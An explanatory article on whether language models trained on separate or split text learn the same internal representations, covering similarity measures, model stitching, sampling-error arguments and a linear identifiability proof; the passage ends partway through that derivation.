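# Do language models trained on different or split data learn the same representations?

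## What would it mean for two models to have the same representation?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To make a prediction, it converts its input into long lists of numbers. The list for a given word or sentence is the model's representation of it. Two models that start training from different random numbers always end up with different weights, and their representations of the same sentence look unrelated side by side. But a simple geometric operation often brings one model's representations close to the other's. Research on representational similarity studies how close they get and why. Some of its methods come from neuroscience, where researchers compare recordings from different brains.

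*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own internal representations, incompatible with all others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful models learn roughly the same representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on one shared statistical model of reality. Models trained on separate texts should still agree if the agreement comes from the world behind the data, but agreement should fade as the overlap between texts shrinks if it comes from shared documents. Testing either prediction requires a definition of agreement, and several are in use.

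### What a language model computes

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss. Because the loss depends only on the output, training doesn't specify what the numbers computed inside the network should look like.

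Most current language models are transformers, which *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes as follows. The network first looks up each token in an embedding table to get a vector of *d* numbers. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Attention blocks move information between positions, while feed-forward blocks work on each position separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Each block adds its output to the existing vector, and a normalisation step rescales the vector between blocks. After the last block, a final matrix called the head turns each vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores become probabilities.

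Most comparisons of language models use the hidden state, which is the running vector at one position after a given block. To compare two models, a researcher feeds both the same *n* inputs, records the hidden state at a chosen layer, and stacks each model's vectors into a matrix with one row per input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, defines a representation as this matrix. A sentence has one hidden state per token, so researchers usually average them to get a single row. This choice can change the result. When Huh and colleagues compared captions in language models with the matching images in vision models, they found agreement when they averaged over tokens, but no strong sign of it when they used only the last token's state.

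### Why the raw numbers do not match

Suppose the twelfth coordinate of the hidden state for "Paris" is 0.7 in model A and −0.2 in model B. This difference is uninformative because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary.

The simplest case is a feed-forward block, where each inner unit has a row of incoming weights and a column of outgoing weights. If two units swap places and keep their weights and biases, the block still computes the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes any reordering of the units with a permutation matrix P, which changes the incoming weights W₁ to PW₁, the bias b₁ to Pb₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ to W₂Pᵀ. A block with 1,000 inner units has 1000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, and all of them give the same function. Training doesn't favour any of them, because, as *Independence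 Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) points out, standard random initialisation has no preferred order of units, and permuting the starting weights permutes the result of the common optimisers in the same way. Unit 12 in one model is therefore no more likely to correspond to unit 12 in a separately initialised model than to any other unit in that block.

Hidden states have a larger freedom. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which QᵀQ is the identity. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that the following changes leave a transformer's output untouched:

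- multiply the embedding table by Q, so that every initial vector x becomes xQ;
- multiply each block's input matrix by Qᵀ on the left, which cancels the rotation before the nonlinear function acts;
- multiply each block's output matrix and output bias by Q, so that what the block adds points in the rotated directions;
- multiply the head by Qᵀ on the left, which cancels the rotation a last time.

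The proof requires that rotating a vector before normalising it gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. This holds for RMSNorm, which only divides a vector by its length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction along which all coordinates are equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Ashkboos and colleagues moved the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices so that the theorem applies. They also used rotation to shrink Llama-2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. They rotated its representations so that the least important directions lined up with single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters while keeping 99% of the model's performance on tasks given without examples.

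The part of the network determines which transformations leave the output unchanged. The nonlinear function in a feed-forward block acts on each inner unit separately, so a rotation there would change the output. For a smooth function such as GELU, only reordering the units is harmless. Theus and colleagues note that within an attention head, any invertible linear map can be applied to one weight matrix and undone in another, because only certain products of matrices affect the result. A claim that two models share individual neurons is therefore stronger than a claim that they share hidden states up to rotation.

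### Grades of sameness

"The same representation" has several possible meanings, from very strict to quite loose. In the table, X and Y are the matrices of hidden states that models A and B compute for the same inputs.

| Grade | What has to hold | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Same architecture, every weight equal | All the other grades, on every input |
| Same coordinates | Y = X | The next four grades, at that layer |
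| Same up to rotation | Y = XQ, with Q orthogonal | An invertible linear map, the same neighbours, and interchangeability |
| Same up to an invertible linear map | Y = XM, with M invertible | Interchangeability through a linear connecting layer |
| Same neighbours | Each input has the same *k* closest inputs in both models | None of the other grades |
| Interchangeable in use | B's upper layers work on A's hidden states after a simple conversion | Similar performance on the task tested |
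| Same output distribution | Equal next-token probabilities on every input | Nothing, in general, about hidden states |

Each of the first four rows implies the next, because equal weights give equal coordinates, equal coordinates are related by a rotation of zero degrees, and a rotation is one kind of invertible linear map. Shared neighbours don't fit into this sequence. A rotation preserves every distance and hence every neighbour, but a general linear map stretches some directions more than others and can change which inputs lie close together. Shared neighbours don't guarantee a linear map either. For example, points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1, 100 and 101, but no linear map takes the first set to the second, because a linear map that keeps 0 and 1 in place must also keep 10 in place.

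When an invertible linear map converts model A's representations exactly into model B's on some set of inputs, the representations are interchangeable on those inputs. If we insert the map between A's lower layers and B's upper layers, the upper layers receive exactly the numbers they would have received from B's own lower layers.

Comparing two models' outputs gives only partial evidence about whether their representations match. Two models can have equal hidden states at one layer and still produce different outputs, because the layers above may differ. If their outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Klabunde and colleagues stress that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. They add that high agreement on one set of inputs may only reflect that those inputs are easy.

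### Three measurements on four points

Real models don't meet any of the strict grades exactly, so researchers need scores that measure how close they come. Three scores recur throughout the literature, and a toy case with four inputs and two coordinates shows how they differ. Let model A place the inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each coordinate averages zero. The first two formulas below assume this centring, which for real data means first subtracting each coordinate's average.

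Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Instead of matching coordinates across models, it first asks how similar the inputs are to each other within each model. The products XXᵀ and YYᵀ are tables of the inner products between all pairs of inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. In its linear form this simplifies to

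CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor uniform scaling affects it. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used measures.

The Procrustes rotation is the single rotation or reflection that best carries one cloud of points onto the other. The distance that remains after it is

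D(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A standard decomposition of XᵀY yields the best Q directly, without a search. Unlike CKA, the method produces a map as well as a number, and a researcher can fit that map on one set of sentences and try it on another.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores everything but the closest inputs. Write S_A(i) for the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in model A, and S_B(i) for the same set in model B. The overlap is then

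overlap = average over i of |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

where the bars count the members of the set. Huh and colleagues used this score with *k* = 10, on sets of about 1,000 inputs. They preferred it because CKA had shown only a weak trend, and because they saw little reason to care how far apart a model places two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The two scores are relatives: restrict the CKA sum to pairs that are neighbours in both models, count all such pairs as equally close, and the neighbour overlap comes out.

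Now let model B be model A rotated by 45 degrees. The point (1, 0) moves to about (0.71, 0.71) and the others move likewise, so every input has new coordinates. The rotation preserves all inner products and distances, so CKA is 1, the overlap is 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

Next let model B be model A with the first axis stretched by a factor of 3, which puts the inputs at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). YᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator of CKA is 36 + 4 = 40. The denominator is √(2² + 2²) × √(18² + 2²), about 51.2, so CKA is about 0.78. The best rotation leaves the points where they are, and the Procrustes distance is √(4 + 20 − 16), about 2.83.

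We compute the overlap using each point's *k* = 2 nearest neighbours. In model A, these are the two points on the other axis. After the stretch, this is still true for (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so each has an overlap of 1. The nearest neighbour of (0, 1) is now (0, −1), at distance 2, and (3, 0) and (−3, 0) tie for second at about 3.16. However the tie is broken, (0, 1) keeps one of its two original neighbours, so its overlap is ½. The same is true for (0, −1), so the average overlap is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 4 = 0.75.

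An overlap of 0.75 is only slightly above chance here, because each point has just three others to choose from, and two neighbours picked at random would match two thirds of the time on average. In general, chance overlap is *k* / (*n* − 1). For 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs that is about 1%, so an overlap of 0.2 would be a strong result. The score also depends on how overlap and closeness are defined. A common variant divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs in at least one of the two sets instead of by *k*, which gives 0.67 for the stretched points. If closeness means the angle between vectors, as it often does in practice, the stretch changes no neighbours in this example and the overlap stays at 1.

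A linear map meanwhile undoes the stretch exactly: divide the first coordinate by 3. By that standard the two models are identical.

The right answer depends on whether the scale of a direction is part of the representation. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should be unaffected by any invertible linear map, because a linear layer that follows can cancel it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training itself is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Separately trained networks also tend to have the same large directions, and a measure unaffected by scale discards that similarity. They also proved that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives every model the same score when the hidden states have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and the inputs' vectors are linearly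 independent. With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 coordinates, a perfect linear map will generally exist between a trained network and pure noise, so a linear fit is evidence only when the map also works on sentences that weren't used to fit it.

CKA also has weaknesses. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a network's representation lowers CKA, even though the network loses no usable information. They also find the scores hard to interpret, because the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 has no clear meaning. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that a few high-variance directions can dominate the score and that model width and depth can inflate it. Its own comparisons include a control that shuffles one model's sentences, so that each row of X is paired with the wrong row of Y. Any similarity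 that remains after the shuffle is not due to the meaning of the sentences.

### Interchangeable in use

Geometric scores leave open whether one model could do anything with another's hidden states. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015 for image networks, tests this directly. Take the layers of model A up to some depth and the layers of model B above a given depth ℓ, freeze both, and train a simple layer *s* to connect them. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

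penalty = min over s of Loss(B's upper layers ∘ s ∘ A's lower layers) − Loss(B)

where ∘ means that the output of the part on the right feeds the part on the left. For transformers the connecting layer is a linear map that treats each token separately. A penalty near zero means that A's representation serves B about as well as B's own. It can even be negative, when A's lower layers are better than the ones they replace. The test has a direction, too: A's states may work in B although B's states fail in A, something that a symmetric score such as CKA cannot register.

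The test needs a connecting layer, but the layer has to be simple. Without one, the test fails even between two copies of the same network with their units in a different order. Bansal and colleagues show that retraining all the upper layers instead can give good results even when the network below them has random weights, so we would learn nothing about A from such a success. To check the simple layer, they used it to stitch an untrained network to a trained one, and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

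However, even a weak connecting layer can succeed for the wrong reason. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks a late layer of one model could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy, although the two layers should be doing different work. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other input that happens to produce right answers, without reproducing the states the receiving layers expect. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also finds that training the connection on task performance can push the receiving model into states far outside its normal range, and examines fitting the connection to that model's actual hidden states instead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that testing only the receiving model's output can miss differences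 in which inputs lead to a given hidden state. Successful stitching is therefore weaker evidence that two models have the same representation than similar geometry is. It is safer to infer from similar geometry that stitching will work, and *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from the alignment of the two models' tables of inner products.

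Activation patching is a stricter test of use. The experimenter overwrites part of a model's internal state while it processes a prompt, then checks whether the output changes in the predicted way. Zhou and colleagues do this across models. They fit a Procrustes rotation on translated sentence pairs, then take the hidden state of an English-only model on a question about a country's capital, rotate it, and write it into a German-only model that is completing a sentence about another country. If the two models share usable content, the German model's prediction should shift towards the capital asked about in the English prompt. Because the rotation is fitted on ordinary sentences and then stays fixed, it can't learn to answer the capital questions, which removes the main worry about stitching.

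### What the two models had in common

A similarity score means little unless we know how the two training sets were related. If two models are trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, any disagreement between them comes from chance in training. Their similarity score is therefore the baseline for other comparisons.

In a disjoint split, the experimenter randomly divides one dataset into two parts that share no items and trains a model on each. Both parts are representative samples of the same population of texts, so their statistics differ only by chance. If the two models agree as well as two models trained on the same data with different random seeds, then the particular documents matter little. This conclusion depends on the division being random. If one part contained novels and the other computer code, they would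 still share no items, but they would not represent the same population.

Two corpora can also partly overlap. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, build pairs of datasets that share a chosen fraction α of their items, from a disjoint split at α = 0 to identical datasets at α = 1. They apply α within every category of the data, so both datasets represent the same population as the overlap varies. In separate experiments, they vary which whole categories the datasets share.

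Convergence is hardest to establish when two models' training data come from different populations, because the statistics of the data differ. The monolingual models of Zhou and colleagues are an example, since an English corpus and a German corpus share almost no sentences and few words, though both describe much the same world.

Published claims often blur these cases by calling models "independently trained", which doesn't specify whether they shared data. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their random initial weights were independent, "even if both models were trained on the same data" or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition works for detecting whether one developer's model derives from another's weights, but not for testing whether separate data lead to the same representation. Commercial models from different companies usually belong to the case of partly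 overlapping corpora, and their α is unknown. Li and colleagues list GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba as all using parts of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and GPT, Llama and PaLM as also sharing Wikipedia and collections of books.

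## Why would two samples of the same text give nearly the same model?

A language model's training text is a sample, and the model's next-token probabilities estimate how often each token follows each context in the population the text came from. Two polls of the same electorate give similar results even if no voter takes part in both, and two halves of a large text collection should give similar probabilities for the same reason. This argument covers only the models' predictions, and extending it to their hidden states takes further mathematics.

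### Sampling error in a single probability

Suppose that a certain word follows a certain context with probability *p* = 0.01 in the population, and that the context occurs *m* times in each half of the data. The simplest estimate of *p* is the share of those occurrences in which the word came next. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and *p*, is √(p(1 − p)/m). The errors in the two halves are independent, so their variances add, and the typical difference between the two estimates is

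√(2p(1 − p)/m)

If the context occurs a million times in each half, the typical difference is about 0.00014. One model might give the word a probability of 1.007% and the other 0.993%. If the context occurs only 100 times in each half, the typical difference is about 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. In about 37% of such halves, the word never follows the context, and a model that only counted would give it a probability of zero. Halving the difference takes four times as much text because of the square root.

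### From one probability to *d* parameters

A real model estimates many probabilities at once through shared parameters. Let θ be the list of its *d* parameters. Suppose that the sample has *n* independent observations and that some value θ* reproduces the population distribution exactly. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the θ that gives the sample the highest probability, which is also the θ with the lowest average training loss.

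Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, a set of course notes, derives how far this estimate falls from θ*. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero at the estimate. At θ* the slope is a sum of *n* random terms that average zero, so its typical size grows as √n, while the curvature grows as *n*. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the distance from θ* to the estimate, which therefore shrinks as 1/√n. For large *n* the error follows a normal distribution:

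θ̂ − θ* ≈ Normal(0, I⁻¹/n)

Here I is the Fisher information, a *d* × *d* matrix that describes how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around θ*. If a parameter strongly affects the predictions, the curvature in its direction is high and the data determine it closely.

The next step turns this error in the parameters into a difference between predictions. KL divergence measures how much worse, in nats per observation, one model predicts data generated by another. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) identifies its curvature with the Fisher information. For two fits A and B with nearly equal parameters, this gives

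KL(A‖B) ≈ ½ ΔᵀIΔ, where Δ = θ̂_A − θ̂_B

The two fits come from independent samples, so the covariance matrix of Δ is twice that of a single fit, or 2I⁻¹/n. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, the expected divergence is

E[KL(A‖B)] ≈ ½ tr(I · 2I⁻¹/n) = tr(identity)/n = d/n

A parameter with a weak effect on the predictions is hard to estimate, but errors in it change the predictions correspondingly little. The Fisher information therefore cancels, and every parameter adds 1/n to the expected divergence between two models fit to separate samples of n examples. Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, review the classical result for a single fit with d parameters, whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by d/(2n). The divergence between two fits is twice as large because both contain sampling error.

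For the word with probability 0.01, *d* is 1, so a million occurrences of its context give an expected divergence of a millionth of a nat. For the whole next-token distribution after that context, *d* is much larger. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so *d* is 50,256, since the probabilities must sum to one. The same million occurrences then give an expected divergence of about 0.05 nats. That figure is rough, because the normal approximation requires every token to have occurred many times.

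### Facts that few documents contain

A similar calculation works for facts. Suppose that *k* documents state some fact, and that a fair coin assigns each document to one half or the other. All *k* land in the first half with probability 2^(−k), and in the second half with the same probability, so the chance that one half lacks the fact is 2^(1−k).

A fact that appears in only one document is always missing from one half. If two documents contain it, the chance that one half lacks it is 50%. The chance falls to about 6% with five documents and 0.2% with ten. The halves can also differ in how often they contain the fact. With ten documents, one half gets at least eight of them about 11% of the time. These figures describe only the data, and a model can still fail to learn a fact that its half contains.

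Two models trained on random halves should therefore agree closely on grammar, common words and widely repeated facts, and much less on rare names and obscure events. Agreement between language models trained on split text does vary with word frequency. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, derive a comparable result for linear denoisers, which clean up noisy images with a single matrix. The variance of these denoisers across training samples falls as 1/*n* once *n*, the number of training images, is large. The images they generate begin to agree along the directions in which the data vary most with little training data, but need far more to agree on fine detail.

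### The population and the split

The argument so far assumes that both samples represent the same population. Krishna (2026), in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, gives an exact identity that shows what happens otherwise. Let Y_A and Y_B be two models' output vectors for the same input, and μ_A and μ_B their averages over all the training samples each model might have received. If the samples are independent,

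E‖Y_A − Y_B‖² = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

When both samples have the same size and come from the same population, the last term is zero and the expected disagreement is exactly twice the variance of one model, whatever the sample size. When the populations differ, the last term generally does not shrink to zero, however much text the samples contain. If a word has probability 0.01 in a given context in one population and 0.02 in the other, a million occurrences of that context in each sample make the sampling error tiny, but the estimates still differ by about 0.01.

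The documents also have to be split at random rather than by subject or date. When Wang and colleagues gave the two halves of an image collection different statistics, the models trained on them generated images that were less alike.

Splitting by website is less harmful if each site is assigned to a half at random, because the halves then don't differ systematically. But it leaves fewer independent units. If ten pages of one site state a fact and no other site does, the fact will be missing from one half, as if *k* were 1. Conversely, if copies of one article fall in both halves, the models share training text and may agree for that reason alone.

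### Why *d*/*n* does not carry over to neural networks

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the formula gives 0.05 nats per token, but neither the parameter count nor the token count fits the derivation.

The *n* in the formula counts independent observations, and tokens in the same document are not independent. An article about Lisbon uses the word "Lisbon" many times, so 10,000 tokens from it provide much less information about the word's general frequency than 10,000 tokens from different articles. Krishna therefore treats each story, paragraph or news article as one observation. *Misspecified models with dependent observations* (White and Domowitz, 1982), for example, extends the theory to dependent data in econometrics, but the token count still can't simply replace *n*.

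The parameter count is also misleading because different weights can give the same function, as with reordered units. In a toy network that predicts *y* = *abx* from two weights *a* and *b*, doubling *a* and halving *b* leaves the prediction unchanged, so a curve of weight pairs fits the data equally well. The likelihood is flat along that curve, so the Fisher information matrix has no inverse and the formula for the error in the weights does not apply. In networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, the weights can be rescaled in this way at every unit. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) illustrates this with the identity ReLU(x) = ReLU(αx)/α, for any positive α. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) contrasts neural networks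 with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The matrix for logistic regression is invertible whenever the input varies, but the matrix for a neural network is not invertible for a wide range of parameters.

Flat directions don't by themselves make two models predict differently. In the toy network only the product *ab* matters, so there is effectively one parameter to estimate. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that covers such models, replaces d/2 with a learning coefficient λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines λ through the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. An ordinary model has λ = d/2, which would be 1 for two parameters, but the toy network's λ is ½.

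*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks whose units compute polynomials. At a typical point, the learning coefficient λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the network's symmetries. In a ReLU network, rescaling removes only one dimension per unit, and a unit may have thousands of weights, so this symmetry alone barely reduces the effective parameter count. How far the theory applies to trained networks is also uncertain. Its precise results concern Bayesian prediction, which averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit, whereas training produces a single setting. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

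Even with the right counts, the sample might be too small for the formula. The derivation keeps *d* fixed while *n* grows without limit, and Ostrovskii and Bach say this hinders its use in modern settings. For a class of linear prediction models that includes logistic regression but not large neural networks, they prove that a sample size on the order of *d*² is enough when the model is correct. Under stronger assumptions, a size roughly proportional to *d* is enough. Geyer notes that we can't tell from the theory whether the approximation is good for a particular sample, and recommends simulation. For language models, the closest equivalent is to train a pair on separate samples and measure how much they differ.

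### A direct test of the 1/*n* rule

Krishna measured this on a small scale, using a simple predictor that guessed a hidden token from counts of which tokens occur near which others. The predictor was smoothed, meaning that after a rarely seen context it relied mostly on each token's overall frequency. Krishna fitted it to pairs of separate samples from children's stories, Wikipedia and news, and enlarged each sample from 512 to 2,048 chunks of 64 tokens. Under the 1/n rule, this fourfold increase should lower the squared disagreement by 75%, but it fell by only 5 to 40%.

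Smoothing explains most of the shortfall. If a context occurs N times and the smoothing strength is α, the variance of the smoothed estimate is proportional to N/(N + α)². When N rises from α to 4α, this variance falls by only 36%, because more data reduces the noise in the counts but also makes the predictor give them more weight. At very small N the variance is close to zero, since both predictors rely almost entirely on the same overall frequencies. Agreement is therefore not always weak where data are scarce, because two models can agree on rare patterns when neither has learned anything about them.

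Krishna also trained small neural networks on the same samples. Each pair started from the same initial weights and used the same random seed, so only the text differed. With the fourfold increase in data, their disagreement fell by 73 to 82%, close to the 75% expected under the 1/n rule. This is weak evidence for the rule, because Krishna fixed the number of training steps, so the networks went through the larger samples fewer times. That alone may have reduced disagreement, since training for longer increased it in all nine combinations of text source and sample size. The largest samples had about 131,000 tokens, so the result may not carry over to large models.

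*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast a language model's loss falls as its training text grows, without counting parameters. It uses two statistics of the text, which are how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more context. The predictions closely matched the results of training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on two text collections.

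Two models that both predict nearly as well as possible must make similar predictions. Suppose each model's average loss is within ε nats of the lowest that any predictor could reach. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the probabilities the two models give to any set of next tokens differ by at most √(2ε) on average over contexts, which is 0.2 for ε = 0.02. Nobody knows the exact lowest possible loss for natural text, so it is hard to say how small ε is for a real model.

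### What inductive bias has to supply

The classical argument also relies on each training run finding the single best fit. When a model has more parameters than there are observations, many different functions may fit the training data perfectly, so the architecture and training method determine which one the model learns. Two runs will agree only if this inductive bias leads both to similar functions.

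A shared preference for small weights leads two training runs to agree only when the data have a simple enough structure. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights and each half of the data supplies 100 noise-free examples. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the smallest weights that fit the examples perfectly, so both runs follow the same rule. If the inputs vary equally in all 1,000 directions, each half covers a different set of 100 directions, and the cosine similarity between the two solutions is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. If the inputs vary in only 20 directions, the 100 examples determine all 20 relevant coefficients, and both runs reach the same solution.

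The starting weights can matter too, because gradient descent leaves them unchanged in every direction the training examples don't cover. If inputs vary in all 1,000 directions, two runs on the same 100 examples would make different predictions for new inputs if they started from different random weights. In the 20-direction case, the unchanged part of the weights never affects a prediction, so starting from different weights doesn't make the predictions differ.

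Language has too many possible contexts for a model to learn each one separately. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in any training set. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) describe the same obstacle for images in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. Without strong constraints, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Yet two of their networks, trained on separate sets of about 100,000 face photographs, produced nearly identical images. The researchers attribute this similarity to powerful inductive biases.

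A useful inductive bias in a language model has to pool similar contexts. Suppose each model treats 50 contexts as equivalent, and each context occurs 100 times in its half of the data. The model then estimates the probability of a word whose true probability is 0.01 from 5,000 occurrences instead of 100, and the typical difference between the two models' estimates falls from 0.014 to 0.002. Pooling causes errors when the contexts are not equivalent. If the word's true probability in one of them is 0.03, both models will still put it near 0.01, so they will agree on a wrong estimate.

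### When both models approach the same wrong answer

The derivation of d/n assumed that some setting of the parameters reproduces the population exactly. When no setting does, statisticians call the model misspecified. One example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous one. After "The keys to the cabinet", it can use only "cabinet", which is followed by a singular verb more often than a plural one. Two such models trained on separate halves of a large collection would both give "is" a higher probability than "are". More text would bring their probabilities closer together but wouldn't correct the mistake.

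Halbert White analysed this case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). Under certain conditions, maximum likelihood still converges to the parameters whose distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence. *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models* (2009) restates the result for a family of regression models and notes that it requires identifiability, which here means that there is only one best setting of the parameters. If two best settings are equally close to the true distribution but make different predictions, sampling noise can lead models trained on the two halves to different settings.

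Geyer shows that the classical derivation holds almost unchanged for a misspecified model, with θ* now standing for the best approximation. The variance of the slope, G, equals the curvature, H, in a correct model, but the two can differ in a misspecified one, so Ostrovskii and Bach replace *d* with an effective dimension, d_eff = tr(H⁻¹G). The expected gap between two fits, weighted by the curvature of the loss, is then d_eff/n. The effective dimension can be larger or smaller than *d*. For example, if we fit a normal curve with a fixed standard deviation of 1 to normal data whose real standard deviation is 3, the only parameter is the mean, but d_eff is 9.

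For a single fit, the expected divergence from the truth has two parts:

E[KL(truth‖fit)] ≈ KL(truth‖best approximation) + d_eff/(2n)

The first part is a form of bias that stays the same however large the sample is. Commenges (2008) calls it the misspecification risk in *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood*. The second part comes from model variance and shrinks as the sample grows. Comparing two models trained on separate halves measures only the variance, because both models have the same bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues make the same distinction when they define generalisation as near-zero model variance and note that this definition ignores bias.

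A predictor that doesn't depend on its training data has no variance. In Krishna's experiment, a baseline that always gave each token the same fixed frequency had zero disagreement by construction. The neural networks showed a milder form of this effect. At the largest sample size, the pairs trained on news agreed most closely, but their squared error was only 1.2% lower than the baseline's. The pairs trained on children's stories disagreed more than four times as much, and their error was 21% lower than the baseline's.

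Even a model with no bias in this sense would only match the population of texts its training data came from. If most documents that mention an event give the wrong date, both halves will contain the mistake many times, and two well-trained models will both learn it.

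## Do models that predict alike have to represent alike?

The sampling argument doesn't extend to hidden states, because many different internal computations can produce the same probabilities. The last hidden state is a special case, since only one matrix separates it from the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used this to prove that if two models make exactly the same predictions, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. Real models never predict exactly alike, though, and it is hard to extend the result to models whose predictions are only nearly equal.

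### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let f(x) be the vector that a transformer computes for the context x just before the head, and let *d* now stand for the length of that vector. The head contains a vector g(y) of the same length for every token y. A token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, so its probability is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, and so do many image classifiers. The proof assumes nothing about how the network computes f, so the two models can differ in architecture and depth.

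Suppose that model 1, with vectors f and g, and model 2, with vectors f′ and g′, give every token the same probability after every context. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

f(x)·g(y) − ln Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − ln Z′(x)

The terms ln Z(x) and ln Z′(x) depend on the context in a complicated way, but they are the same for every token. We can therefore pick a reference token y₀, write down the same equation for it, and subtract:

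f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

Each side is now the log-odds of y against y₀, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This is one linear equation in the *d* unknown numbers of f(x), so *d* independent equations determine them. Choose *d* tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a square matrix L. Model 2's differences for the same tokens form L′. The *d* equations then read

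Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

and because L has an inverse,

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A depends only on the output vectors, so the same A works for every context. Roeder and colleagues assume that L′ is invertible too, which makes A invertible.

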